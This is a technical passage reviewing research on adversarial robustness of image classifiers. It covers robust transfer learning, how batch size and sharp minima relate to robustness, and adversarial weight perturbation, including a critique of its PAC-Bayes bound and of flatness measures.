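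Networks trained with L2 attack limits of 3 and 1 worked best for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the best limits for the other datasets were about ten times smaller. Resolution may explain the difference, because CIFAR pictures are tiny. Enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each original pixel over many new ones, so differences between classes become large compared with the attack limit. When the researchers shrank the other datasets to CIFAR's resolution and enlarged them again, the best limits became similar to CIFAR's.

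Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar conclusion after fine-tuning 14,400 networks. Starting from a robust network helped most when the new task had few training images and looked least like ImageNet. They attribute this advantage to robust networks relying more on shapes than textures. After fine-tuning on Stylized-ImageNet, where textures don't help identify objects, the robust network reached 64.2% accuracy and the ordinary one 36.1%.

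The kind of attack used in the original training also affects how well a network transfers. Utrera and colleagues cite work by Ali Shafahi and co-authors in which a network trained against L-infinity attacks transferred to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 less accurately than an ordinary one. The network Utrera and colleagues trained with an L2 limit of 3 transferred better.

A network adapted from a robust one isn't necessarily robust itself. Shafahi and co-authors found that networks lose robustness as developers retrain more of their layers. They may keep more of it if developers train only a new linear classifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that networks that were more vulnerable on ImageNet were usually more vulnerable on new tasks after this kind of transfer. A developer who needs both accuracy and robustness on the new task therefore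 has to test the adapted network under attack, and may have to train it adversarially again.

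## Are networks trained with large batches less robust?

Ordinary training settings, such as batch size, can also affect how well a network withstands attacks. Batch size is the number of examples used to compute each weight update. Large batches save time because many processors can share the work. But Yao and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches were much easier to fool, even though their clean accuracy was almost unchanged. The researchers linked this vulnerability to sharp minima. However, their attack was weak, and their measure of sharpness depends on the scale of the weights. Later experiments with adversarial training found much smaller differences of about one to five percentage points between batch sizes, and large batches did better in some of these experiments.

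### Large batches and sharp minima

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 16 gives about 11 times as much noise as a batch of 2,048. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) proposed that this noise helps by pushing the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss, called sharp minima, until they reach one wide enough to hold them. With large batches, they suggested, the noise is too weak to do this and the weights stay in a sharp minimum.

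They trained six networks with batches of 256 and again with batches containing 10% of the training data, in each case until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss in a small box around the final weights, where each weight w could change by at most 0.001(|w| + 1). The sharpness score is the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss. Four of the results are:

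| Data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues also switched from small batches to large ones partway through training. Switching early gave sharp solutions and no gain in accuracy, while switching later gave flatter solutions and better accuracy. This fits their explanation, in which small batches first find a wide valley and large ones then settle in it.

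Another of their experiments shows that sharp solutions can generalise well. They added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, the large-batch network then still had a sharpness score of 469, but it reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the small-batch network.

Large batches also mean fewer updates. One pass through CIFAR-10 gives 3,125 updates with a batch of 16 but about 24 with a batch of 2,048. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes researchers who attributed the lost accuracy to the small number of updates and eliminated the loss by adding more. The title of *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) gives the same remedy. According to the survey, other researchers lost no accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 when they set the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and built up to that rate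 gradually at the start of training.

### Finding the largest eigenvalue

Keskar and colleagues considered the Hessian's eigenvalues too expensive to compute. Yao and colleagues computed the largest ones by power iteration, which needs only the product of the Hessian H with a vector v. This product is

$$Hv = \nabla_w\big(v^\top \nabla_w L(w)\big).$$

The computer starts with a random v and takes the dot product of v and the gradient of the loss. The result is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to the weights gives Hv. The computer rescales Hv to length 1, uses it as the new v and repeats.

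The method works because any v is a sum of eigenvectors, and each multiplication by H multiplies each part by its own eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has eigenvalues 4 and 2. Starting from v = (1, 0), the estimate vᵀHv is 3, and it rises to 3.6, 3.88 and 3.97 after one, two and three rounds. Yao and colleagues continued until the relative error was about one in 10,000, and found the 20 largest eigenvalues of some networks this way.

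### Robustness fell, but clean accuracy did not

Their main network, C1, has two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture, followed by three fully connected ones. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with eight batch sizes, each time until the training loss was 0.001 or lower. They then attacked it with FGSM at a limit of 0.02, or about 5/255. They repeated every experiment at least three times and found consistent results.

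| Batch size | Largest eigenvalue | Clean accuracy, test data | Accuracy under FGSM, training data | Accuracy under FGSM, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.7% | 48.1% | 30.4% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 76.8% | 49.0% | 31.2% |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.3% | 50.4% | 32.6% |
| 128 | 1.33 | 78.8% | 33.2% | 25.2% |
| 256 | 3.34 | 78.5% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| 512 | 16.9 | 79.3% | 14.2% | 12.9% |
| 1,024 | 51.7 | 78.5% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
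| 2,048 | 80.2 | 77.3% | 4.1% | 3.8% |

Between the smallest and largest batch, the eigenvalue rose 125-fold and test accuracy under attack fell from 30.4% to 3.8%. Clean test accuracy stayed between 76.8% and 79.3%. It was highest with a batch of 512, where the eigenvalue was 26 times as large as with a batch of 16. All eight networks classified every training picture correctly, so their clean generalisation gaps were also similar, at 21 to 23 percentage points. In this experiment, sharpness was far more closely related to robustness than to generalisation.

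The robust generalisation gap shrank from 17.7 points to 0.4, but only because the large-batch network had almost no robustness to lose.

The other networks followed the same pattern. For C2, a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, raising the batch size from 256 to 2,048 lowered accuracy under the same attack from 38% to 16%, while clean accuracy stayed between 79.0% and 80.4%. On MNIST, raising the batch size from 64 to 2,048 lowered accuracy under a stronger attack, with a limit of 0.2, from 53% to 19%. The effect was smaller for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under attack fell from 34.5% with a batch of 64 to 28.4% with 256. That network's published test results for batches of 256 and 512 are identical, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

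Yao and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that large-batch training gets stuck at saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. They tracked the gradient and the largest eigenvalue during training and found that the weights moved into regions of high curvature instead.

The choice of optimiser can also change robustness. *Understanding the Robustness Difference Between Stochastic Gradient Descent and Adaptive Gradient Methods* compares ordinary gradient descent with methods that adapt the step size for each weight. Clean accuracy was similar, but the networks trained with ordinary gradient descent were far more robust.

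### Curvature in the weights and in the inputs

An attacker changes the inputs, not the weights, so it isn't obvious why the loss's curvature in the weights should affect robustness. Yao and colleagues warn that in general it need not be linked to curvature in the inputs. Suppose the loss is (θx − y)², with one weight θ and one input x. Its second derivative is 2x² with respect to the weight and 2θ² with respect to the input, so either can be large while the other is small.

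They measured the gradient and the largest Hessian eigenvalue with respect to the input for each picture, but neither predicted robustness. On test pictures, the average gradient was 10.4 for the network trained with a batch of 512 and 23.6 for the one trained with 32, and the largest eigenvalues were 100 and 235. By these measures the network trained with 512 should be more robust, but it withstood only 12.9% of attacks, while the one trained with 32 withstood 31.2%.

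They also proved a theorem about this input Hessian. It applies to networks whose units compute max(0, z), known as ReLU units, and that train with cross-entropy loss. For such networks, the input Hessian is positive semidefinite almost everywhere, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the output scores with respect to the inputs, and p the vector of label probabilities. The chain rule gives

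$$\nabla_x^2\, \ell = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

For most functions there would be a second term for the curvature of the scores, but the scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the input, so this term is zero except where two linear pieces meet. The matrix in brackets has no negative eigenvalues because, for any vector u, uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)u is the variance of a quantity that equals u_i with probability p_i. The formula also implies that the input Hessian has no more non-zero eigenvalues than there are labels, so at most ten out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

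An attacker searching for the highest loss therefore meets no saddle points within any linear region. The search can still miss the worst change, because the loss can bend downwards at a kink. For example, −max(0, x) has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it bends downwards.

The formula may also explain why input curvature failed to predict robustness. Suppose there are two labels and a picture lies 0.1 from the decision boundary. If the difference between the two scores grows by 20 per unit of distance from the boundary, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.88 and the curvature is 42. If the difference grows by 100 per unit, the probability rises to 0.99995, the curvature falls to 0.45 and the gradient falls from 2.4 to 0.005. But a change of just over 0.1 flips the label in both cases. Greater confidence can therefore make the loss look flat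 around a picture that is just as easy to attack. Yao and colleagues instead suggest that large batches lead to less stable decision boundaries, but this mostly restates the result.

### What adversarial training did to the curvature

In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues trained C3, a version of C2 without batch normalisation, for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 and then added ten passes of adversarial training. The eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the weights became noticeably smaller, which indicates a flatter solution. But clean accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.8% when they trained on FGSM attacks, and to 71.1% with a ten-step version of FGSM. This suggests that flatter solutions don't always generalise better. On MNIST, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 99.3% to 99.5%.

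Adversarial training raised C3's accuracy on pictures altered by FGSM from 15.3% to 63.1%. However, the researchers made these pictures by attacking the original network. Attacking the adversarially trained network directly would almost certainly have reduced its accuracy more.

Large batches led to sharp solutions and adversarial training to flat ones, so the researchers also tried combining large batches with adversarial training. An appendix gives the accuracy of C1 with very large batches, including a column for the alternative of raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

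| Batch size | Ordinary training | Scaled learning rate | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 75.6% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| 10,000 | 75.6% | 10% | 76.0% |
| 25,000 | 70.2% | 10% | 74.1% |
| 50,000 | 55.2% | 10% | 71.2% |

A batch of 50,000 is the whole training set, so each pass gives a single update. At this batch size, adversarial training raised accuracy by 16 points to 71.2%, while the network trained with the scaled learning rate did no better than guessing. The same network reached 77% to 79% with ordinary batches, so adversarial training recovered only part of the accuracy lost by using such an extreme batch size.

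Keskar and colleagues had found that adversarial training did not help large-batch networks. Their CIFAR-10 batches contained 5,000 pictures, and Yao and colleagues gained only half a point with 8,000, so the two results are compatible. Yao and colleagues describe their test as preliminary. A follow-up, *Large batch size training of neural networks with adversarial training* (2018), combines adversarial training with curvature information in a method designed for large batches.

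### Was the attack strong enough?

FGSM takes a single step and often misses harmful changes that a longer search would find. Yao and colleagues report that a ten-step version made no difference in their batch-size experiments, but their other results give reason for doubt. Against the original C3 network, ten steps reduced accuracy to 4.5%, compared with 15.3% for one step. On MNIST, ten steps reduced accuracy only to 77.3%, compared with 60.4% for one step, although a well-tuned ten-step attack should not do worse than a single step.

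Under the usual limit of 8/255, strong attacks leave ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with almost no accuracy, though this experiment's limit was only 5/255. C1 may therefore have kept 30.4% accuracy with a batch size of 16 mostly because FGSM is a weak attack. If a stronger attack reduced every version of C1 to nearly zero, the experiment would show only that FGSM works better on large-batch networks. A fairer test would use a strong attack with a limit small enough that some networks keep some of their accuracy.

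Batch size can distort the attack as well as the training. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks are weaker when generated for many images at once, which they link to vanishing gradients. This problem is unlikely to explain Yao's result, because attacking each network at its own training batch size would have made the large-batch networks look more robust, not less.

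### Does the largest eigenvalue measure sharpness?

The first section's two-weight example showed that rescaling weights can change the Hessian without changing the network's outputs. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output the same. But it divides the curvature in the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies the curvature in the second layer's by α². Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can therefore be rescaled into an equivalent one whose largest eigenvalue is as large as one likes. In deeper networks, the same rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once.

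Keskar's main sharpness score has the same weakness. If one layer's weights are small enough, the box that the score searches around them includes zero, where the network gives the same output for every input and has a high loss. Dinh and colleagues could not show this for a second version of the score, which searches only 100 random directions. That version also gave higher values for large batches. For one CIFAR-10 network, it was 137 with large batches and 2.2 with small ones. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reported artificial tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

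Yao and colleagues reply that this problem does not arise when the network stays the same and only the training settings change. But training itself could have rescaled the weights. C1 uses batch normalisation after each convolutional layer, so doubling the weights of such a layer leaves the outputs unchanged and cuts its curvature to a quarter. Small-batch training makes many more updates, and Keskar and colleagues found that it ended three to ten times as far from its starting point as large-batch training did. If the weights also became three to ten times as large, the curvature in those layers would fall by a factor of 9 to 100 from scale alone. That could account for much of the 125-fold difference in C1's eigenvalue. Comparing the sizes of the weights would show whether it did.

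Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested the eigenvalue directly. They multiplied the weights of all convolutional layers in a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 by 2 or by ½, relying on batch normalisation to cancel the change. They also trained the network with other methods, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat solutions.

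| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, batch size 128 | 1,990 | 37.2% |
| Same network, weights doubled | 505 | 37.2% |
| Same network, weights halved | 7,936 | 37.2% |
| Batch size 8 | 3,132 | 41.8% |
| Adam | 540 | 42.5% |
| Entropy-SGD | 5,773 | 41.4% |

Rescaling changed the eigenvalue almost 16-fold between the two extremes but had no effect on robustness. The network trained with a batch size of 8 was more robust than the one trained with 128, as Yao and colleagues would predict, but its eigenvalue was higher, when they would predict a lower one.

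Stutz and colleagues conclude that the largest eigenvalue does not correlate with robustness, but their data are slightly less clear. Across the nine differently trained networks for which they list eigenvalues, the rank correlation between eigenvalue and robust error is about 0.58. Yao and colleagues would expect a correlation in this direction, but with only nine networks it could easily be chance. The eigenvalue also rose as robust overfitting set in during a single training run, so it may still be useful for following one network over time. To compare different networks, Stutz and colleagues used flatness measures that account for the scale of the weights.

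### Is it the batch size or the learning rate?

The noise in training depends on the learning rate as well as the batch size, because a larger step magnifies the error in the gradient. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) found that the ratio of learning rate to batch size largely determines how wide a minimum training reaches, and that a higher ratio goes with better generalisation. Yao and colleagues trained their networks under the same conditions for each batch size. If those conditions included the learning rate, the ratio was 128 times lower at a batch size of 2,048 than at 16, and a higher learning rate might have prevented some of the loss of robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training* (Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam, 2019) took up this idea in response to Yao's result and observed that networks trained with a constant ratio generalise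 better.

*Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (2023) extends the argument to adversarial training. Its theory predicts that robustness carries over better to new data when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is higher, and experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a strong positive correlation between learning rate and robust accuracy on test data. Smaller batches should have the same effect, but adversarial training is already slow and they would make it take too long.

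Direct comparisons of batch sizes in adversarial training give mixed results. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a batch of 128 works well on CIFAR-10 and that scaling the learning rate helps with other sizes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that, with a scaled learning rate, a batch of 512 gave 0.88 points more robust accuracy than 128. In its experiments with added unlabelled images, the largest batch, 1,024, beat the others by at least 0.66 points. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille gained about one point by reducing the batch from 4,096 to 1,024 or 2,048, but 512 and 8,192 were slightly worse than 4,096.

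Large batches did best when networks were trained on a great deal of generated data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) kept the initial learning rate fixed and got the highest robust accuracy from its largest batch size, 2,048. Bartoldson and colleagues also chose 2,048 for datasets of more than ten million images, after comparing robust accuracy in preliminary runs.

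Overfitting may explain why the best batch size depends on the data. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) found that, in adversarial training, batch size mainly changes how noisy the gradient is. Stutz and colleagues found that small batches can delay and reduce robust overfitting, though they compared batches of 8 and 128 on networks trained without early stopping. A network has little opportunity to memorise its training data when that data includes millions of generated images, so there is less overfitting for the noise to reduce.

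For ordinary networks, the effect of batch size also depends on the attack. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 to 2,048 and tested them against two kinds of attacker who cannot see the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates adversarial examples for other networks and tries them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker alters a picture repeatedly and watches how the target's output changes. For networks trained on the full dataset, the largest batch raised accuracy under the transfer attack to 26%, while smaller batches did not improve it. Batch size made almost no difference to accuracy under the query attack, although that attack was limited to 500 queries per picture. When the researchers divided the data among several networks and combined their predictions, larger batches made the combined system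 more robust to transfer attacks but somewhat less robust to query attacks.

Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect. For a single network, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 31%, but lowered accuracy under the query attack from 26% to 20% and clean accuracy from 95% to 89%. Zimmer and Karame use curvature to explain why the two attacks responded differently. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they found that curvature in the weights and in the inputs rose together. A network with a more sharply curved loss has gradients that differ more from those of the attacker's networks, so fewer attacks transfer to it. But an attacker who can query it directly can fool it with a smaller change to the input.

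## What does adversarially perturbing the weights achieve?

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) targets sharpness more directly than changing the batch size does, by applying a worst-case change to the weights at each step of adversarial training. Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. On CIFAR-10, AWP prevents most of the robust overfitting and raises peak robust accuracy by up to about 3.5 points. Clean accuracy sometimes rises and sometimes falls. The mathematical argument for the method gives no guarantee at the settings the researchers used, so the support for it is experimental.

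### Sharpness and the robust gap

The network that withstood attacks on 84% of its training pictures and 43% of its test pictures was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes. Wu and colleagues tracked its weight loss landscape by moving the weights in random directions and measuring the loss on attacked pictures. Until robust test accuracy peaked at pass 103, the robust generalisation gap was small and the landscape was flat. After that, the gap widened and the landscape became steadily sharper. They saw the same pattern with two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and under an L2 limit. A learning-rate schedule that delayed the widening of the gap until about pass 175 also delayed the sharpening.

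Two earlier groups had looked for this connection without finding it. They attacked the original network once and reused the altered images for every nearby setting of the weights. An attack designed for one set of weights is weaker against another, so this method underestimates how much the loss rises. Wu and colleagues instead ran a new PGD attack at each setting.

TRADES, MART, robust self-training and early stopping all gave a smaller robust gap and a flatter landscape than plain adversarial training run to the end. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on test data, because it ended training when the network withstood attacks on only about 60% of its training images.

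These observations don't show that sharpness causes the gap, since memorising the training pictures might produce both. To test whether flatness helps, one has to flatten the landscape deliberately and see whether robust accuracy rises.

### Two worst cases at once

Write ρ(w) for the average training loss under attack. A change v in the weights raises it by ρ(w + v) − ρ(w), which measures sharpness in the direction v. Adding this rise to the original loss gives simply ρ(w + v), so a developer can reduce both by minimising the loss at the changed weights. AWP uses the worst change within a limit:

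$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here w_l is the set of weights in layer l, and v_l is the change to them. All the pictures share the same v, so it has to raise the average loss, and it may lower the loss on some pictures.

The limit γ is a fraction of each layer's size, which avoids the rescaling problem that affects the Hessian. In the earlier example, where the network outputs b·max(0, ax), the weights a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function but have very different Hessians. With γ = 0.1, the worst change to either pair raises both weights by 10%, which takes the output from 1 to 1.21 and the loss from 0 to 0.044.

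For a small γ, calculus gives an approximate formula for the worst rise in the loss. If g_l is the gradient with respect to layer l, the rise is largest when each v_l points along g_l and has the full permitted length, so

$$\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\;\approx\;\gamma\sum_{l}\|w_l\|\,\|g_l\|.$$

Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes each layer's gradient by the inverse factor, so each product of a weight and its gradient in the sum stays the same. In practice, the gradient is an estimate from one batch, which is usually nonzero even at a point where the gradient over the whole training set is zero.

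### One training step

With the default settings, each step has four parts:

1. Attack each picture in the batch with ten steps of PGD, using the current weights w.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the attacked pictures with respect to the weights, and move each layer along its part of the gradient by γ times the layer's size. This gives w + v.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + v, on the same attacked pictures, and make an ordinary training adjustment.
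4. Subtract v.

With η for the learning rate, the whole update is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; (w+v)-\eta\,\nabla\rho(w+v)-v.$$

The two v terms outside the gradient cancel, so the network never keeps the harmful change. The change only determines where the gradient is computed. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), takes the same kind of step on clean inputs.

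The linear classifier from the first section, with weights (2, −1), shows the effect on a single example. The input attack with ε = 0.4 changed the input to (0.6, 0.9) and left a margin of 0.3. With γ = 0.1, the worst weight change is about (−0.12, −0.19), which points directly away from the attacked input and lowers the margin to 0.06. If the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), its gradient is 14% longer at the changed weights than at the original ones, so a training step raises the margin more. Only the gradient's length changes in this example, but in a network with several layers and many pictures per batch, its direction changes too.

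AWP adds little training time, because adversarial training with ten PGD steps already computes eleven gradients per batch and AWP needs only one more. Wu and colleagues measured an increase of about 8%. Finding v with five or ten steps instead of one made almost no difference to robust accuracy. Alternating between attacking the inputs and the weights helped only slightly.

### How much robustness does it add?

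The table gives robust accuracy on test data for ResNet-18, measured with 20 steps of PGD. "Best" is the highest value during training, and "final" is the value after 200 passes.

| Dataset and limit | Best, plain | Best, AWP | Final, plain | Final, AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L-infinity | 53.4% | 59.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 52.8% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 27.2% | 30.7% | 20.8% | 30.3% |
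| SVHN, L2 | 66.9% | 72.6% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 69.2% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 41.3% | 45.6% | 35.3% | 44.7% |

On CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, perturbing the weights raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 10.3 points, from 44.4% to 54.7%. Most of that gain comes from avoiding robust overfitting, which early stopping can also do. It is fairer to compare the highest robust accuracy reached during training, which rose by 2.6 points. That gain is still notable, because Wu and colleagues confirmed Rice and colleagues' finding that the usual remedies for overfitting don't beat early stopping.

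AWP doesn't always prevent overfitting. On SVHN under the L2 limit, the AWP network lost 4.8 points between its peak and the end of training, while the plain network lost 1.8.

AWP's effect on clean accuracy depends on the dataset and the threat model. Under the L-infinity limit, AWP lowered final clean accuracy from 84.6% to 81.1% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 89.9% to 92.6% on SVHN. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because CIFAR pictures are more complicated than digits. Image complexity can't be the whole explanation, since AWP raised clean accuracy on all three datasets under the L2 limit.

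They also added AWP to five training methods for WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with γ = 0.005. "Pre-training" means adversarially fine-tuning a network already trained on other data. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP | Robust, without AWP | Robust, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.1% | 85.6% | 52.6% | 54.0% |
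| TRADES | 84.7% | 85.4% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| MART | 84.2% | 84.4% | 51.1% | 54.2% |
| Pre-training | 87.9% | 88.3% | 54.9% | 57.4% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 88.3% | 59.5% | 60.1% |

Robust accuracy rose for all five methods. Clean accuracy rose slightly for three and fell for two. Because robust accuracy also rose under AutoAttack, AWP probably does more than make the network harder for PGD to attack. But Wu and colleagues chose the version of each network that did best on the test set, separately for each attack, so all the robust accuracies are probably a little too high. This should have less effect on the differences between networks with and without AWP, because they chose both in the same way.

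Robust self-training gained the least robustness from AWP, about half a point, and had the largest drop in clean accuracy. It already trains on many extra images, which also reduces overfitting, so AWP may have had less overfitting left to correct.

### Random changes and large changes

Training with random changes to the weights needs no extra gradient, but Wu and colleagues found that it hardly works, even though a flat solution should withstand any small change. Random changes barely affected robust accuracy on test data for γ up to 0.3, and lowered it from 0.6 upwards. To make the landscape about as flat as AWP did with γ = 0.005, random changes needed γ = 1, a change as large as the weights themselves, which made the network hard to train.

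Most of the difference comes from the number of weights. ResNet-18 has about 11 million, and in that many dimensions a random step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Typically only about 1/3,300 of its length lies along the gradient, so a small random step barely changes the loss.

AWP also does harm if γ is too large. It worked well for γ between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.02, the landscape was the flattest and the robust gap was the smallest, but, as with early stopping, the flattest network was not the most robust. Robust accuracy fell on both training and test data because the changes to the weights were so large that the network could no longer fit the training data well.

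Random changes can be the better choice when the weights will be noisy, as they may be on some low-power hardware. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to tolerate such noise, using either SAM or random changes. SAM's worst-case changes gave better results than any random ones when the noise was small, but worked poorly when it was large. The paper also found that adjusting the size of the changes as the loss landscape evolves during training helps.

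### Does a PAC-Bayes bound justify the method?

Wu and colleagues support AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee for a network with random noise u added to its weights. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from a "prior" distribution P, which the analyst must choose without using the training data.

Take the loss to be 1 if an attack on an example succeeds and 0 otherwise, so that ρ(w) is the robust error on the training data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected robust error on new data is at most

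$$\rho(w)+\Big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\Big\}+4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

The term in braces is the average sharpness. Wu and colleagues argue that the last term is constant if the noise is proportional to the size of the weights, so the gap depends on sharpness. The worst rise in loss within a region is at least as large as the average rise there, so by reducing the worst rise, AWP would lower an upper bound on the sharpness term.

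The bound printed in their paper has a misplaced bracket, so the logarithm is not divided by n. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 14.5, which alone would make the last term about 15. The formula above follows the original bound in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017), which divides both parts by n.

The printed value of the KL term is also wrong. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every weight and the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with the same σ, the KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Setting σ = α‖w‖ gives 1/(2α²), but Wu and colleagues print 1/(2α). If α equals the γ of 0.005 that they used for the WideResNets, the correct value is 20,000 instead of 100. The last term of the bound is then about 2.5, so the bound is vacuous. With γ = 0.01, which they used in some other experiments, the last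 term is still about 1.3. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives a version of the bound with a slightly smaller constant, but that only reduces the 2.5 to 1.8.

Even this calculation is too generous, because σ is the size of the noise in each weight, while γ limits the total length of the change in a layer's weights. For a network with 11 million weights, noise with σ = 0.005‖w‖ has a total length of about 17‖w‖, which is far outside the region in which AWP searches for the worst change. The argument that the worst rise exceeds the average rise therefore doesn't apply. To give the noise a total length of 0.005‖w‖, σ must be about 3,300 times smaller, which makes the last term about 3,300 times larger.

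A wider prior reduces the KL divergence. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* shows in an appendix how to choose the best width without breaking the rule about training data. The method fixes a list of possible widths in advance and gives each a share of the failure probability δ, much as Xu and Mannor did with their partitions. The table omits the small term this list adds to the bound.

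| Calculation, with n = 50,000 and γ = 0.005 | KL divergence | Last term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Printed KL value, bracket corrected | 100 | 0.19 |
| Correct KL value | 20,000 | 2.5 |
| Noise as long as AWP's limit | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | about 8,500 |
| Same noise, best width of prior | 5.9 × 10⁷ | about 138 |

The bound is informative only with the mistaken KL value. AWP may well reduce the sharpness term, but the last term is so large that the bound allows any robust error up to 100%. Neyshabur and colleagues had warned that low sharpness alone does not ensure generalisation, and that a useful measure must also account for the size of the weights.

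### Are the solutions flatter?

Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots. Stutz and colleagues measured it with two quantities. Average-case flatness is the average rise in the loss under attack when the weights change at random:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{w+\nu}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big).$$

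Worst-case flatness replaces the average over ν with the maximum. For both measures, lower values mean a flatter solution, and each layer's change is limited to a fraction ξ of the layer's size. The experiments used ξ = 0.5 for random changes but only 0.00075 for the worst change, because the loss rises much faster in the worst direction. The inputs were attacked again with PGD for every weight change.

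Across all their CIFAR-10 networks, average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss under attack on test data, so flatter networks were generally more robust. For worst-case flatness, which is closer to what AWP optimises, the correlation was only 0.54. Stutz and colleagues point out that this measure depends more on the choice of ξ, which makes it harder to compare between methods. When they measured average-case flatness with the clean loss instead, the correlation was 0.27.

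These correlations are with the loss under attack, not robust accuracy. A network that gives all ten CIFAR-10 labels equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, and many overfitted networks have a higher loss than that under attack. Reducing such a high loss often just makes the network less confident in its wrong answers. Below 2.3, reducing the loss raises accuracy more directly.

The table shows seven of their networks. The two columns on rises in loss give average-case and worst-case flatness. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, measured at the end of training except in the last column.

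| Training method | Robust accuracy, training data | Robust accuracy, test data | Average rise in loss | Worst rise in loss | Test data, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 89.3% | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 45.4% |
| AWP | 56.9% | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 46.4% |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 43.3% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 46.6% |
| AutoAugment | 52.1% | 46.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 46.5% |
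| Entropy-SGD | 53.9% | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 43.1% |
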